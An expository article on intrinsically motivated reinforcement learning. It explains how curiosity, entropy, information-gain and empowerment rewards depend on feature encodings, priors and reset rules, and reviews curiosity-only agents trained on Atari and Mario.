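# How feature choices and environment design set the goals of intrinsically motivated agents

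## What an intrinsic reward is and where a designer's choices enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with is its *environment*. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) defines the return as a sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, but rewards far in the future count almost as much when γ is close to 1.

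Designers usually write a reward for a particular task. For example, a game-playing agent gets points, and a robot arm gets more reward the closer it comes to the object it should reach. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) calls this an *extrinsic* reward, because an expert supplies it for that task. Extrinsic rewards work well when they come often, and badly when the agent has to do many things right before the first one arrives. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an *intrinsic* reward as one that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. It doesn't refer to a task, and might be given for observations the agent failed to predict or for reaching places it has seldom visited. Some researchers add an intrinsic reward to an extrinsic one, and others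 train agents on it alone.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) lists hunger with boredom and curiosity as an intrinsic drive. Aubret and colleagues count hunger as extrinsic because the agent acts to get food, even though the signal arises inside the body. Following earlier work by Oudeyer and Kaplan, they require that an intrinsically motivated agent have no prior assumptions about what its observations mean. It is not clear that any working agent meets this condition.

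### Four families of intrinsic reward

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives and sorts them into three families: curiosity, entropy and competency. It includes information gain in the curiosity family, but the formula for information gain is different enough to treat it as a fourth family.

The *curiosity reward* is a prediction error:

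r_t = ‖f(φ(x_t), a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here x_t is the observation at time t and a_t is the action. The *feature map* φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, and f is a learned model that predicts the next list. The reward grows with the difference between the predicted features and the actual ones. If the model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the actual features are (0.2, 0.9), the reward is 0.4², or 0.16. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) treats this reward as a special case of *surprise*, the negative log-probability −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t). When the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, surprise equals the squared error, up to a constant and a scale.

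*State entropy* measures how widely and evenly the agent's visits spread. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, write it as

H(d_π) = −E_{s∼d_π}[log d_π(s)]

where d_π(s) is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that policy π spends in state s. An agent that divides its time equally among four rooms scores two bits. One that stays in a single room scores zero.

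*Information gain* is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about how its world works:

E[D_KL(p(θ | ξ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ‖ p(θ | ξ_t))]

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters of the world, s_{t+1} for the next state and ξ_t for the history so far. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates this version with a neural network. A coin shows how information gain differs from surprise. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, every toss brings one bit of surprise but no information gain. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the first toss brings one bit of gain and later tosses bring nothing.

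*Empowerment* measures control:

𝓔(s) = max_{p(a)} I(A; S′ | s)

I is the mutual information between the agent's action A and its later sensor reading S′, which is the number of bits that one carries about the other. Empowerment is high where the agent's actions lead to many outcomes that its sensors can tell apart. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that, in a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach, so a grid cell with four open neighbours and four possible moves has an empowerment of two bits. Skill discovery, a closely related method, trains a set of behaviours that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach.

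These rewards can favour opposite choices in the same environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) derives the optimal policies for an imaginary machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent chooses permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play keeps a display of random digits and colours running under a rule the agent already knows, but the agent gives up the answer that inspection would provide. Every optimal policy for discounted surprise chooses play, as does every optimal policy for empowerment, because the buttons can still change a digit in that mode. The optimal policies for discounted information gain choose inspection. Each reward ranks the two modes even though its formula has no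 term for alarms or displays.

### One step of a curious agent

To run an intrinsic reward formula, a designer has to supply an observation channel, a feature map, a class of models, an environment with its own dynamics, and rules for when an episode ends and where the next one begins. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) describe their agent in enough detail that each of these can be identified in a single step. One of the agent's environments is a set of nine rooms joined by corridors in a version of the video game *Doom*.

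At each step, the game draws a colour frame, and software converts it to greyscale, shrinks it to 42 by 42 pixels and stacks it with the previous three frames. The resulting 7,056 numbers are the agent's *observation channel*. Two walls that differ in hue but not in brightness produce the same numbers, and nothing the agent computes later can recover the difference. The researchers could have given the agent the player's coordinates instead without changing the game.

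The policy then picks one of four actions (forward, left, right or nothing), the game repeats that action for four frames during training, and the *dynamics* of the environment produce the next picture. Designers decide how the rooms connect, what each action does, and how much happens at random. The randomness matters because, as Burda and colleagues point out, even a perfect model leaves an expected surprise equal to the entropy of the transition, so an agent rewarded for surprise will seek out the most random thing it can find.

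Next, the *feature map* reduces each stack of 7,056 numbers to 288. Pathak and colleagues learned these features rather than picking them by hand. They trained a neural network, φ, on the task of working out which action the agent took from the features before and after a step. Their choice of task still reflects a judgement about what matters, made before the agent has seen anything. They wanted features that register what the agent controls and what affects it beyond its control (a car with another driver), but ignore everything else that changes the picture (leaves moving in a breeze).

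The side task may also fail to carry out the judgement. Burda and colleagues warn that features trained this way may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, which could include the car. They say features should be compact, stable and sufficient, where "sufficient" means containing "all the important information". The formula for the curiosity reward does not specify which information is important.

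The designer chooses a *model class* when choosing f, a second network that takes the features and the action and predicts the next 288 numbers. It produces a single guess. Suppose a door opens onto one of two rooms with equal probability, and the features of the two rooms lie a distance d apart. The best single guess is the midpoint, and the squared error stays at d²/4 however long the agent trains. A model that could assign a probability to each room would leave one bit of surprise, whatever d is. So the model class determines whether a door onto two very different-looking rooms earns more reward than a door onto two similar ones. Belikov describes the same weakness in bell-curve models, which place their average between two peaks. With information gain, the choice is explicit, because Houthooft and colleagues have to state a prior over θ and pick a family of networks before they can calculate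 the gain.

The reward is the squared error times a scaling factor, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The designer's remaining choice is the *rule for resets and episode ends*. In the *Doom* task, an episode stops when the agent finds a vest or after 2,100 steps. Even without any reward for the vest, such a rule sets it apart from other objects, because reaching it cuts off any curiosity reward left in that episode. Burda and colleagues hide the end-of-episode signal from their agents because it can leak information about the task. In the Atari game *Breakout*, they note, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. They kept the reset itself, which returns the agent to an opening scene it can already predict, so dying earns it little curiosity reward.

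### The test for a hidden goal

The question is whether changing one of these five choices, with the reward formula fixed, changes the behaviour that the agent prefers. Here, "prefers" means only that one behaviour has a higher expected return than another. J(π; c) denotes the expected return of policy π under a design c, where c lists the observation channel, the feature map, the model class, the dynamics and the reset rules. For a design c′ that differs from c in one entry, the preferred behaviour changes if the policies that maximise J(π; c′) bring about different outcomes from those that maximise J(π; c).

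An agent's *hidden goal* is a preference among outcomes that does not appear in the reward formula and comes from a *designer prior*, an assumption that a designer built in about what matters or what is likely.

The test has to compare facts about the world, such as which rooms the agent enters, because a comparison in terms of φ would shift whenever φ did. Changes to the environment need extra caution, since a new wall can force a detour without changing which destination ranks highest. A trained agent's behaviour also depends on how well it learned, not only on its reward. For example, an agent that predicts raw pixels may explore poorly just because pixels are hard to predict. Viteri and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the optimal policies directly, but that is possible only in very small worlds, so experiments on larger ones can't fully separate the effects of the reward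 from those of learning.

Any agent, including one that collects points, behaves differently in a different maze. But anyone can read the point-collecting agent's goal from its reward and then check whether the maze serves it. Intrinsic rewards are meant to be more general. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as "local, universal and task-independent", and they also report that several choices in applying it can affect the result. Both statements can be true because the same formula covers a bacterium in a sugar gradient and a person with a bank account, while what counts as control in each case depends on the sensors that somebody attributes to them.

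Some recent definitions of empowerment explicitly include the designer's choices. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix C to select which components of the future state "the agent seeks to control". Setting C to the identity matrix selects the whole state, but the designer still has to decide which quantities make up the state. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment, given a time horizon and a convention for sensor resolution.

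A positive result on the test would show that a choice affects behaviour. It would not show that the choice favours what the designer wanted or that the designer intended the effect, though people easily confuse these three claims.

A television that changes channel at random can keep a curious agent in front of it, a large effect that nobody wants outside a demonstration. The reset in an Atari game discourages a curious agent from dying, which suits anyone hoping for a high score, but the game's makers were presumably thinking of human players. Burda and colleagues suggest more generally that curiosity aligns with many game scores because game designers are good at guiding players forward. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the scores, and they did not study the designers' intentions. In the examples of the leaves and the car, the designers stated their intentions,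 and the open question is whether the features do what they hoped.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Paired runs or an exact calculation can show that a choice has an effect. Showing that the choice favours what the designer wanted requires an independent measure of that outcome, such as a game score the agent never receives, and results for the alternatives the designer didn't choose. Showing that the designer intended this requires a record of their reasons, ideally one made before the result. A designer can introduce a hidden goal without intending to, because an assumption can steer an agent even if nobody noticed making it.

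The designer's role matters to the hope that an agent could find its own goals from curiosity alone. Belikov asks whether intrinsic rewards could lead artificial networks to adapt, specialise and organise themselves without a shared external objective, and is encouraged by biology, where nobody wrote a reward function. But evolution did shape what animals find rewarding. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that in artificial intelligence the engineer has to do this. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) adds that intrinsic objectives still depend on what there is to know or do in the agent's particular world, and can overfit to it.

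If the test comes out positive, designers still choose part of an agent's goals even after they remove the score from its reward. They do so through the screen resolution, the side task that trained the features and the rule for what happens after death, where few people would think to look for a goal. It is also hard to attribute what the agent learns to curiosity itself, at least until someone has run the same formula with different features or in a different environment.

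## How the same reward formula changes when the observations are encoded differently

The simplest way to run the test for a hidden goal is on paper, by replacing the feature map φ in a small example and working out which behaviour now ranks highest. For some reward families, a change of units is enough to change the top-ranked behaviour, while for others it stays the same until the features lose information.

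### Prediction error and the choice of units

Suppose an agent observes two features, its own position and the brightness of a lamp. It can move around or stand still and watch the lamp. When it moves, the expected squared prediction error is 0.04 for position and zero for brightness. When it watches, the error is 0.01 for brightness and zero for position. Both errors come from randomness in the environment (a slippery floor, a flickering bulb), so training doesn't reduce them. The curiosity reward is the sum of the squared errors, so the agent moves because moving earns more reward than watching.

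If a designer switches to a light meter with a different scale, the brightness feature might be multiplied by 3. An error three times as large has a square nine times as large, so watching the lamp earns 0.09 while moving still earns 0.04, and the agent watches the lamp. The new readings contain the same information as the old ones, since dividing by 3 recovers them. The two activities earn the same reward when the factor is 2, and any larger factor favours the lamp.

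A better predictor can't undo this, because the best guess at three times the brightness is three times the best guess at the brightness. In general, if e is the list of errors and the designer recodes the features with a matrix A, the reward becomes

‖Ae‖² = eᵀAᵀAe

and AᵀA acts as a table of weights on the errors. A rotation of the features leaves the reward alone. Multiplying every feature by the same number scales all rewards together, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies unless the designer is also adding a game score.

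Repeating a feature has the same effect as changing its units. If five features all carry the same brightness reading, watching earns 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and the lamp again gives the higher reward. In a learned feature map with hundreds of outputs, it would be hard to know how many respond to the same thing.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is itself a design choice, because it gives a typical change in brightness the same weight as a typical change in position. If the standard deviations are 0.2 for brightness and 1 for position, watching now earns 0.01/0.2² = 0.25, which widens the lamp's lead. The standard deviations also depend on what the agent was doing when somebody measured them.

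This sensitivity to units comes from the fixed-width bell curve behind the squared error, and surprise in general doesn't share it. Suppose the model forecasts a full probability density and learns how wide it should be. If f is an invertible recoding of x, the surprise changes from −log p(x) to

−log p(x) + log|det J_f(x)|

where J_f, the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each new feature changes with each old one. The size of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches a small volume around x. Tripling the brightness adds log 3 to the surprise of every observation, whatever the agent does, so the ranking stays the same.

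When the agent can end its episode early, the choice of units can determine whether it gains by doing so. Suppose the model correctly forecasts the agent's position with a bell curve whose standard deviation is one centimetre. The expected surprise is about 2 bits per step if position is measured in centimetres, but about −4.6 bits if it is measured in metres, because the same probability is spread over far fewer units. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore gains by prolonging the episode in the first case and by ending it in the second. Hiding the ends of episodes, as Burda and colleagues did for other reasons, removes this effect.

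### State entropy and the number of cells in a room

State entropy depends on what counts as a separate state. Suppose an agent can divide its time among four rooms in any proportion. Entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. If the designer's map has one cell per room, the best policy spends 1/4 of its time in the fourth room. Splitting that room into 13 cells brings the total to 16 and raises the room's share of the time to 13/16.

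Each of these policies does badly on the other map. Dividing time equally among the rooms scores the full 2 bits on the first map, but at most 2.93 of a possible 4 bits on the second. Spending 13/16 of the time in room four scores 4 bits on the second map, but only 0.99 on the first. Room four needn't be large, because a dial with 13 positions that the agent can turn would have the same effect as 13 patches of floor.

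The reason is that entropy over cells splits into two parts:

H(cells) = H(rooms) + Σ_m q(m) H(cells within room m)

where q(m) is the share of time in room m. A room with n cells can add up to log n to the second part for each unit of time spent there. Room four therefore offers a bonus of up to log₂ 13, about 3.7 bits, and the other rooms offer none.

*Beyond Action Entropy* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for entropy over actions. Suppose n actions are interchangeable, each has payoff U, and the designer weights entropy by β. The optimal policy then chooses the group with probability proportional to n·exp(U/β), which is equivalent to adding β log n to the group's payoff. If four groups contain 1, 1, 1 and 13 actions, all with equal payoffs, the policy chooses the last group with probability 13/16.

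When a program is trained to repair computer models of microbial metabolism, many different lists of edits can amount to the same repair. One training method therefore merged equivalent repairs before measuring diversity. Given 32 attempts at each model, the program repaired 20.1% of the models, compared with 17.9% for the underlying learning algorithm alone and 17.1% for that algorithm with ordinary action entropy added. The new method also rewarded newly discovered repairs, so merging may not account for the whole gain.

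Merging requires a rule for when two things are the same. Gong and colleagues had a good rule, which was to drop any edit if the model matched the same laboratory results without it. An agent exploring rooms has no laboratory results to match, so someone has to decide whether the 13 parts of room four are 13 places or one.

### Continuous features

Positions and joint angles vary continuously, so there are no cells to count. The usual substitute is differential entropy, h(X) = −E[log p(X)], where p is now a density. Claude Shannon worked out what happens to it under an invertible recoding in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, his 1948 paper on information theory:

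h(f(X)) = h(X) + E[log|det J_f(X)|]

Shannon described the entropy of a continuous variable as "relative to the coordinate system", because it gives equal volumes equal weight and the coordinates determine which volumes are equal.

If f is linear, its Jacobian J is the same matrix A everywhere, so every policy's entropy changes by log|det A| and the ranking of policies stays the same. If f is nonlinear, the change is the average of log|det J| over the states the agent visits, so it differs from one policy to another.

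In a ten-metre corridor, changing how position is encoded can reverse which of two policies has the higher entropy. One policy spreads its time evenly over the left 4 metres and has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The other spreads its time evenly over the right 6 metres and has log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Measuring in feet adds 1.71 bits to both, so their order stays the same. But if the position code stretches the left 4 metres to 8 units and leaves the scale of the rest alone, the first policy scores 3 bits and the second still scores 2.58. An agent free to use the whole corridor would then spend 57% of its time on the left instead of 40%. A camera at the left end would distort the corridor in a similar way, since a step close to the lens crosses more of the picture.

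It is possible to make entropy immune to nonlinear recoding as well, by measuring it against a stated reference distribution. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, writes this version as

G(Q, P) = −E_Q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

where Q is the distribution of interest, here the agent's visits, and P is the reference. Recoding stretches both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The score is at most zero, and reaches zero when the visits match the reference. Ordinary entropy is the special case in which the reference is uniform, as Strimmer points out, so an agent that maximises it is already being compared with a particular P. It just happens to be one that the coordinates supply.

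Hazan and colleagues include this kind of objective among their alternatives to plain entropy. The agent tries to match a given distribution over states. In the four-room example, the designer could choose a reference distribution that assigns 1/4 to each room, and therefore 1/52 to each of the 13 small cells. The best policy then spends 1/4 of its time in room four on either map. The designer still has a preference among rooms, but it is explicit in the formula.

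### Nearest neighbours and the meaning of "far"

For an agent that sees images, nobody can list the states or write down their density. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, observes that exploration is then "inextricably intertwined with representation learning". The common workaround is to look at distances. If a visited point is far from its nearest neighbours, it probably lies in a thinly visited region. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ELEMENT*, write the standard estimate as

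H ≈ (d/N) Σ_i log ρ_i + constant

where N is the number of visited points, d is the number of features, and ρ_i is the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour. The agent raises its entropy by reaching observations whose features are far from those it has already collected.

"Far" needs a definition. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) takes these distances "in an appropriate norm", which leaves open what makes a norm appropriate. There is also a theorem that all pairs of objects are equally similar until their features are weighted. Even accurate raw coordinates can mislead because, as Aubret and colleagues note, two states with similar coordinates need not be neighbours in the environment. For instance, an agent may have to travel a long way between two points that are centimetres apart on opposite sides of a wall.

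Two well-known methods get their distances from an encoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and so serves as φ. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) introduces one of them, Active Pre-Training (APT). APT makes two copies of each image, alters them with small random shifts and changes of colour, and trains the encoder to place the copies close together and away from other images. This discourages the encoder from separating images that differ only in these ways, which makes sense for a robot under changing light but less sense in a control room where the important event is a light turning from green to red.

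Liu and Abbeel want exploration to be as task-agnostic as possible, and they describe the encoder as a module that other researchers can replace. Replacing it would leave the reward formula unchanged but could change what the agent explores.

Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, avoid the training step. In their method, RE3, the encoder's weights are random and never change, and the reward is

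r(s_i) = log(‖y_i − y_i^{kNN}‖ + 1)

where y_i is the encoder's output for state s_i and y_i^{kNN} is its k-th nearest neighbour. Random weights might seem to leave no room for a designer prior. But Seo and colleagues attribute their success to the "strong prior of convolutional architectures". Such a network applies the same small filters all over the image, so even without training it responds to local patterns. They also tried other encoders and found that the choice affected how quickly agents learned their tasks.

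A fixed encoder also has the advantage of keeping a scene's features constant. Li and colleagues argue that if the encoder drifts, the same scene gets new features, so the agent can reach spurious new "states" without doing anything meaningful. APT runs this risk because it keeps training its encoder while the agent explores.

The "+ 1" in the RE3 reward keeps the logarithm from becoming very negative when two points nearly coincide, but it also means that the overall scale of the features can change which behaviour scores higher. Suppose behaviour A has two steps with neighbour distances of 2 and 2, and behaviour B has two steps with distances of 0.5 and 6. The sum of the plain logarithms depends on the product of the distances, 4 for A and 3 for B, so A scores higher at any scale. With the "+ 1", the products are 3 × 3 = 9 and 1.5 × 7 = 10.5, so B scores higher. Multiplying all the features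 by 10 changes the products to 21 × 21 = 441 and 6 × 61 = 366, and A scores higher again.

APT's formula also adds 1, but as published it first raises each distance to the power of the number of features, which is 15. A distance of 0.5 then gives almost no reward, while a distance of 2 gives 15 bits. This makes a distance of one unit a threshold for what counts as new, although a unit has no particular meaning in a learned feature space.

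Even without the "+ 1", rescaling a single feature can distort the reward by changing which points are neighbours. With unlimited data, the estimate would approach the true entropy and rescaling would only shift it by a constant, but agents have to choose their actions with far less data.

### Why mutual information is safer, and where it still depends on the designer

Information gain and empowerment are both forms of mutual information, which is a difference between two entropies:

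I(X; Y) = h(Y) − h(Y | X)

An invertible recoding of Y adds the same average stretch to both terms of the mutual information, so it cancels. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves that mutual information is unchanged by any continuous one-to-one recoding of either variable, even one that adds dimensions. Tripling the lamp's brightness, copying it into five features or stretching half the corridor therefore does not change exact information gain or exact empowerment. The same is true of skill discovery to the extent that its reward is the mutual information between a skill's label and the states the skill reaches.

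Features that discard part of the observation can lower mutual information but never raise it, and they may lower it more for one behaviour than for another.

In the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, inspection mode displays its answer about the alarm as a digit, and the buttons in play mode also work by changing a digit. Suppose the designer's features keep the display's colour and the alarm signal but drop the digit. The agent then learns nothing from inspection at startup and can't detect any effect of the buttons. An agent rewarded for information gain used to choose inspection, and one rewarded for empowerment used to choose play, but both are now indifferent between the modes.

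The designer also has to choose the variables. To calculate empowerment, Viteri and colleagues consider a sequence of button presses and count only the last observation. In play mode, where display and alarm readings alternate, empowerment is one bit if the last reading comes from the display and zero if it comes from the alarm. If the designer counted all the observations after four presses, empowerment would be two bits at every point after startup.

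With an information-gain reward, changing what the agent is uncertain about can reverse its preference. In the original example, every policy eventually collects the same two bits about the alarm, and the agent prefers inspection because it provides one of them immediately. Suppose the designer also makes the agent uncertain whether the display's colours are fair or biased in one direction, with both equally likely. By playing, the agent can gain up to one further bit about this, whereas inspection shows it a single random colour and then turns the display off. An agent that values later rewards almost as much as early ones will switch to play.

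The prior has a similar influence. Viteri and colleagues describe a small world with two hidden bits, in which the agent can read only one before the display goes blank permanently. If each hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, reading either gives one bit of information. If the prior instead gives the first a 90% chance of being 1, reading it gives only 0.47 bits on average, so the agent reads the second, and if the two priors are swapped, it reads the first.

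However, Viteri and colleagues prove that the prior doesn't affect which policies maximise total undiscounted information gain if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, the prior rules out no world, and some policy can learn everything the others could. The agent's priorities start to matter when it can't answer every question or has to consider which to answer first.

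A uniform prior also depends on how the unknown quantity is encoded. Suppose a designer knows only that a cart travels at between 1 and 2 metres per second. A uniform prior on its speed gives a 1/2 chance that it exceeds 1.5 metres per second, while a uniform prior on the time it takes per metre gives a 1/3 chance. Re-encoding the quantity leaves the probabilities unchanged if the designer converts the old prior to match, but assigning a uniform prior to the new encoding creates a different prior.

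This section has so far dealt with exact values, but working agents usually have to rely on estimates. Czyż and colleagues tested estimators of mutual information on problems with known answers, many of which they made by bending or stretching the variables in simpler problems. These changes left the true values the same but altered the estimates, even with large samples. The estimators had the most trouble when the variables were twisted into a spiral.

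Feature weights can return even in a reward based on information gain. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) start with the information that a sequence of states carries about the parameters of a world model. This can't be calculated exactly for a deep network, so they train an ensemble of M networks and treat each as equally likely to be correct. Finding out which network is correct yields at most log M of information, and a single observation could provide all of it, leaving nothing to reward afterwards. They therefore build the reward from the networks' squared disagreements, summed over all features. This keeps the reward useful for longer, but tripling a lamp's brightness again multiplies its contribution by nine.

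The table below shows whether changing the encoding can alter which policy ranks highest under each objective. Every row assumes fixed-length episodes, and every row except the nearest-neighbour one assumes exact calculation.

| Objective | Rescaling features | Nonlinear invertible recoding | Discarding information | Changing the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | Yes, unless all features share one factor | Yes | Yes | No explicit prior, though the model class plays a similar role |
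| Surprise under a full density model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the forecasts |
| State entropy over cells | No, unless it moves the cell boundaries | No, if it only relabels cells | Yes, as when cells merge | Yes, if a new reference replaces the uniform one |
| State entropy over continuous features | No | Yes, unless the reference is carried along | Yes | Yes, through the reference |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy (APT, RE3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No explicit prior, though the encoder and distance play a similar role |
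| Information gain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Empowerment | No | No | Yes | Only if the agent is unsure how the world works |

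## Agents driven only by curiosity in 54 environments

Small worked examples can show that an encoding changes what an intrinsic reward favours, but not what a curious agent will do in a world built for another purpose, such as a video game. In 2018 Burda and colleagues tested this by training agents on only the curiosity reward in 54 environments and measuring how many points they scored. In many games the points rose as training went on, although the agents never received them as reward. The claim that curiosity lines up with what game designers reward goes back to this experiment.

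The environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* with a curious agent on each side, two Roboschool robot simulations, and two mazes made with the Unity game engine. In the mazes, agents were also rewarded for reaching a goal. In the other environments, the researchers used the score only for evaluation. They warned that it was a rough proxy for exploration, since points can be arbitrary.

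The agents saw the screen in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and most of them trained in 128 copies of a game at once. Before training, a random agent played 10,000 steps so that the researchers could rescale the observations by their mean and standard deviation. The units of the curiosity reward therefore depended partly on what a random agent saw near the start of each game.

### Four ways to encode the screen

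Burda and colleagues kept the reward formula fixed and tried four feature maps. The simplest leaves the image unchanged, so the model has to predict every pixel, including unimportant details. Small errors across the image can outweigh a change that matters to the player.

Another map is a convolutional network with frozen random weights, like the encoder in RE3. It turns each observation into 512 numbers whose meaning never changes. The information it discards depends on the architecture and the chance values of the weights, so it may drop something essential without anyone noticing.

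In a variational autoencoder, one network compresses the picture into a short list of numbers, and another rebuilds the picture from that list. The list therefore keeps whatever helps to rebuild the picture, which can include noise. If the rebuilding error is a sum over pixels, a large background can count for more than a small ball. The features also change as the networks learn, which changes the curiosity reward.

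Inverse-dynamics features, which Pathak and colleagues had used in *Doom* the year before, are trained to identify the agent's action. They keep the parts of the screen that reveal the action, such as the player's own figure, and may lose the rest. They also change during training. None of the four feature maps was certain to be compact, stable and sufficient at once, so Burda and colleagues compared them experimentally.

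### How far curiosity got

Burda and colleagues compared the four maps on eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, and agents that predicted pixels did badly in all of them. This may reflect how hard pixels are to predict more than what the reward favours. The autoencoder did no better than the random network or inverse dynamics and trained less steadily, so the researchers left it out of their tests on the full set of Atari games.

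Curious agents collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the 48 games when they used inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% when they used random features. For most of training, these shares were slightly lower, at 71% and 67%. Inverse-dynamics features outperformed random features in 55% of the games, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

A random agent is easy to beat because it presses buttons without any plan and its moves tend to cancel out. In the *Doom* maze of Pathak and colleagues, it often got stuck against a wall. Burda, Edwards and colleagues reported in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps and locked doors, a random agent picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Almost any consistent behaviour that kept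 an agent alive could beat that. So the 75% figure means that curious agents usually learned some consistent behaviour that the game happened to reward, but in a quarter of the games they didn't.

In *Breakout* and a few other games, Burda and colleagues found that agents driven only by curiosity scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. There is also some evidence that an arbitrary reward would not work as well. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward in *Doom* with random numbers drawn from several distributions, none of their agents reached the goal.

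In other games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than the random one. Burda and colleagues suggest that either the points have little to do with exploring or the agent explores inefficiently, but they don't determine which applies. A 2016 classification of Atari games by Bellemare and colleagues lists both as easy to explore, meaning that an agent trained on the score finds points without any special effort. Inefficient exploration therefore seems less likely than the agents' curiosity rewarding them for something other than scoring.

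In *Super Mario Bros.*, the 2017 agents of Pathak and colleagues crossed a little over 30% of the first level. Jumping over the pit at 38% takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Burda and colleagues used a faster simulator and a different learning algorithm and trained for about 100 times longer, and their agent got through several levels. When they ran 2,048 copies of the game at once instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The reward formula was the same as in 2017, though the large run used random features. How far an agent gets therefore depends partly on how well it was trained, and a poor score in another game might also reflect too little training.

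The feature map made a clearer difference when an agent moved to a new level. The researchers trained agents on Level 1-1 and then continued training them on another level, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. On Level 1-2, which has a similar colour scheme, the earlier training helped with both random and inverse-dynamics features. On Level 1-3, where they report that the colours change from day to night, it helped only with inverse-dynamics features. One likely reason is that changing the colours alters many of a random network's outputs, while inverse-dynamics features depend on cues that reveal the agent's action, such as Mario's movement, and these stay much the same. The comparison covers only two new levels, and Burda and colleagues call for more testing.

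In the 2017 experiments, an agent trained on Level 1 covered a distance of 319 on Level 3 without further training, while an agent trained on Level 3 from the start for the same number of iterations covered 12. When the first agent then trained on Level 3 with curiosity, its distance fell to about 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that it reached a point it couldn't pass and had already learned to predict everything before that point. It had almost no curiosity reward left and no task reward to maintain its skill, so its policy slowly decayed. They compare this to boredom.

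The robot simulations are harder to judge. In one, a paddle had to handle two balls, and the number of bounces rose during training. In the other, the Ant, a robot with eight joints, developed a gait that resembled walking. The evidence for walking is a video, because the Ant's usual score, the distance it covers along a track, means little when the robot is free to go in any direction.

### Why a curious agent avoids dying

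Burda and colleagues hid the end-of-episode signal because the signal alone would have influenced their agents. A learning algorithm normally ignores rewards that come after an episode ends, so an agent learns to stay alive if every step earns a positive reward, whatever the reward is for, and to die quickly if every step earns a negative one. Without the signal, death was an ordinary transition from one picture to another, and rewards after the restart still counted.

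In a simple example, the end-of-episode signal roughly doubles how much return an agent loses by dying. Suppose an agent deep in a game can earn a curiosity reward of 1 per step indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 100. If it dies, it must replay the first 100 steps of the game, earning only 0.2 per step, to get back to where it was. With the signal, the return after death is zero, so the agent loses 100 by dying. Without the signal, the return after death is about 49, so it loses about 51.

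In this example, removing the signal halves the penalty for death. The other half comes from the game's rule that a new life starts at the beginning. Early in training, the opening is as new to the agent as everything else, so dying carries no penalty, but one develops as the opening becomes familiar. Burda and colleagues give this explanation for why the curious agents learned to avoid dying in the games.

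The later paper on random network distillation (RND) illustrates the argument with a human player, Alice, who tries a risky jump towards what may be a secret room. If she fails, she loses the time it takes to replay the familiar part of the game. An agent that ignores rewards after a game over would value failure at zero and might never try the jump. Burda and colleagues tested this in *Montezuma's Revenge* with agents that received only the RND reward, which is higher for unfamiliar observations. Agents whose return included rewards after a game over found more rooms, and one run reached 21.

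A curious agent can also get that far when its return stops at the end of each episode. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) describes one that predicts its own learned features several steps ahead. It visited more than 20 rooms on average without using the game's score.

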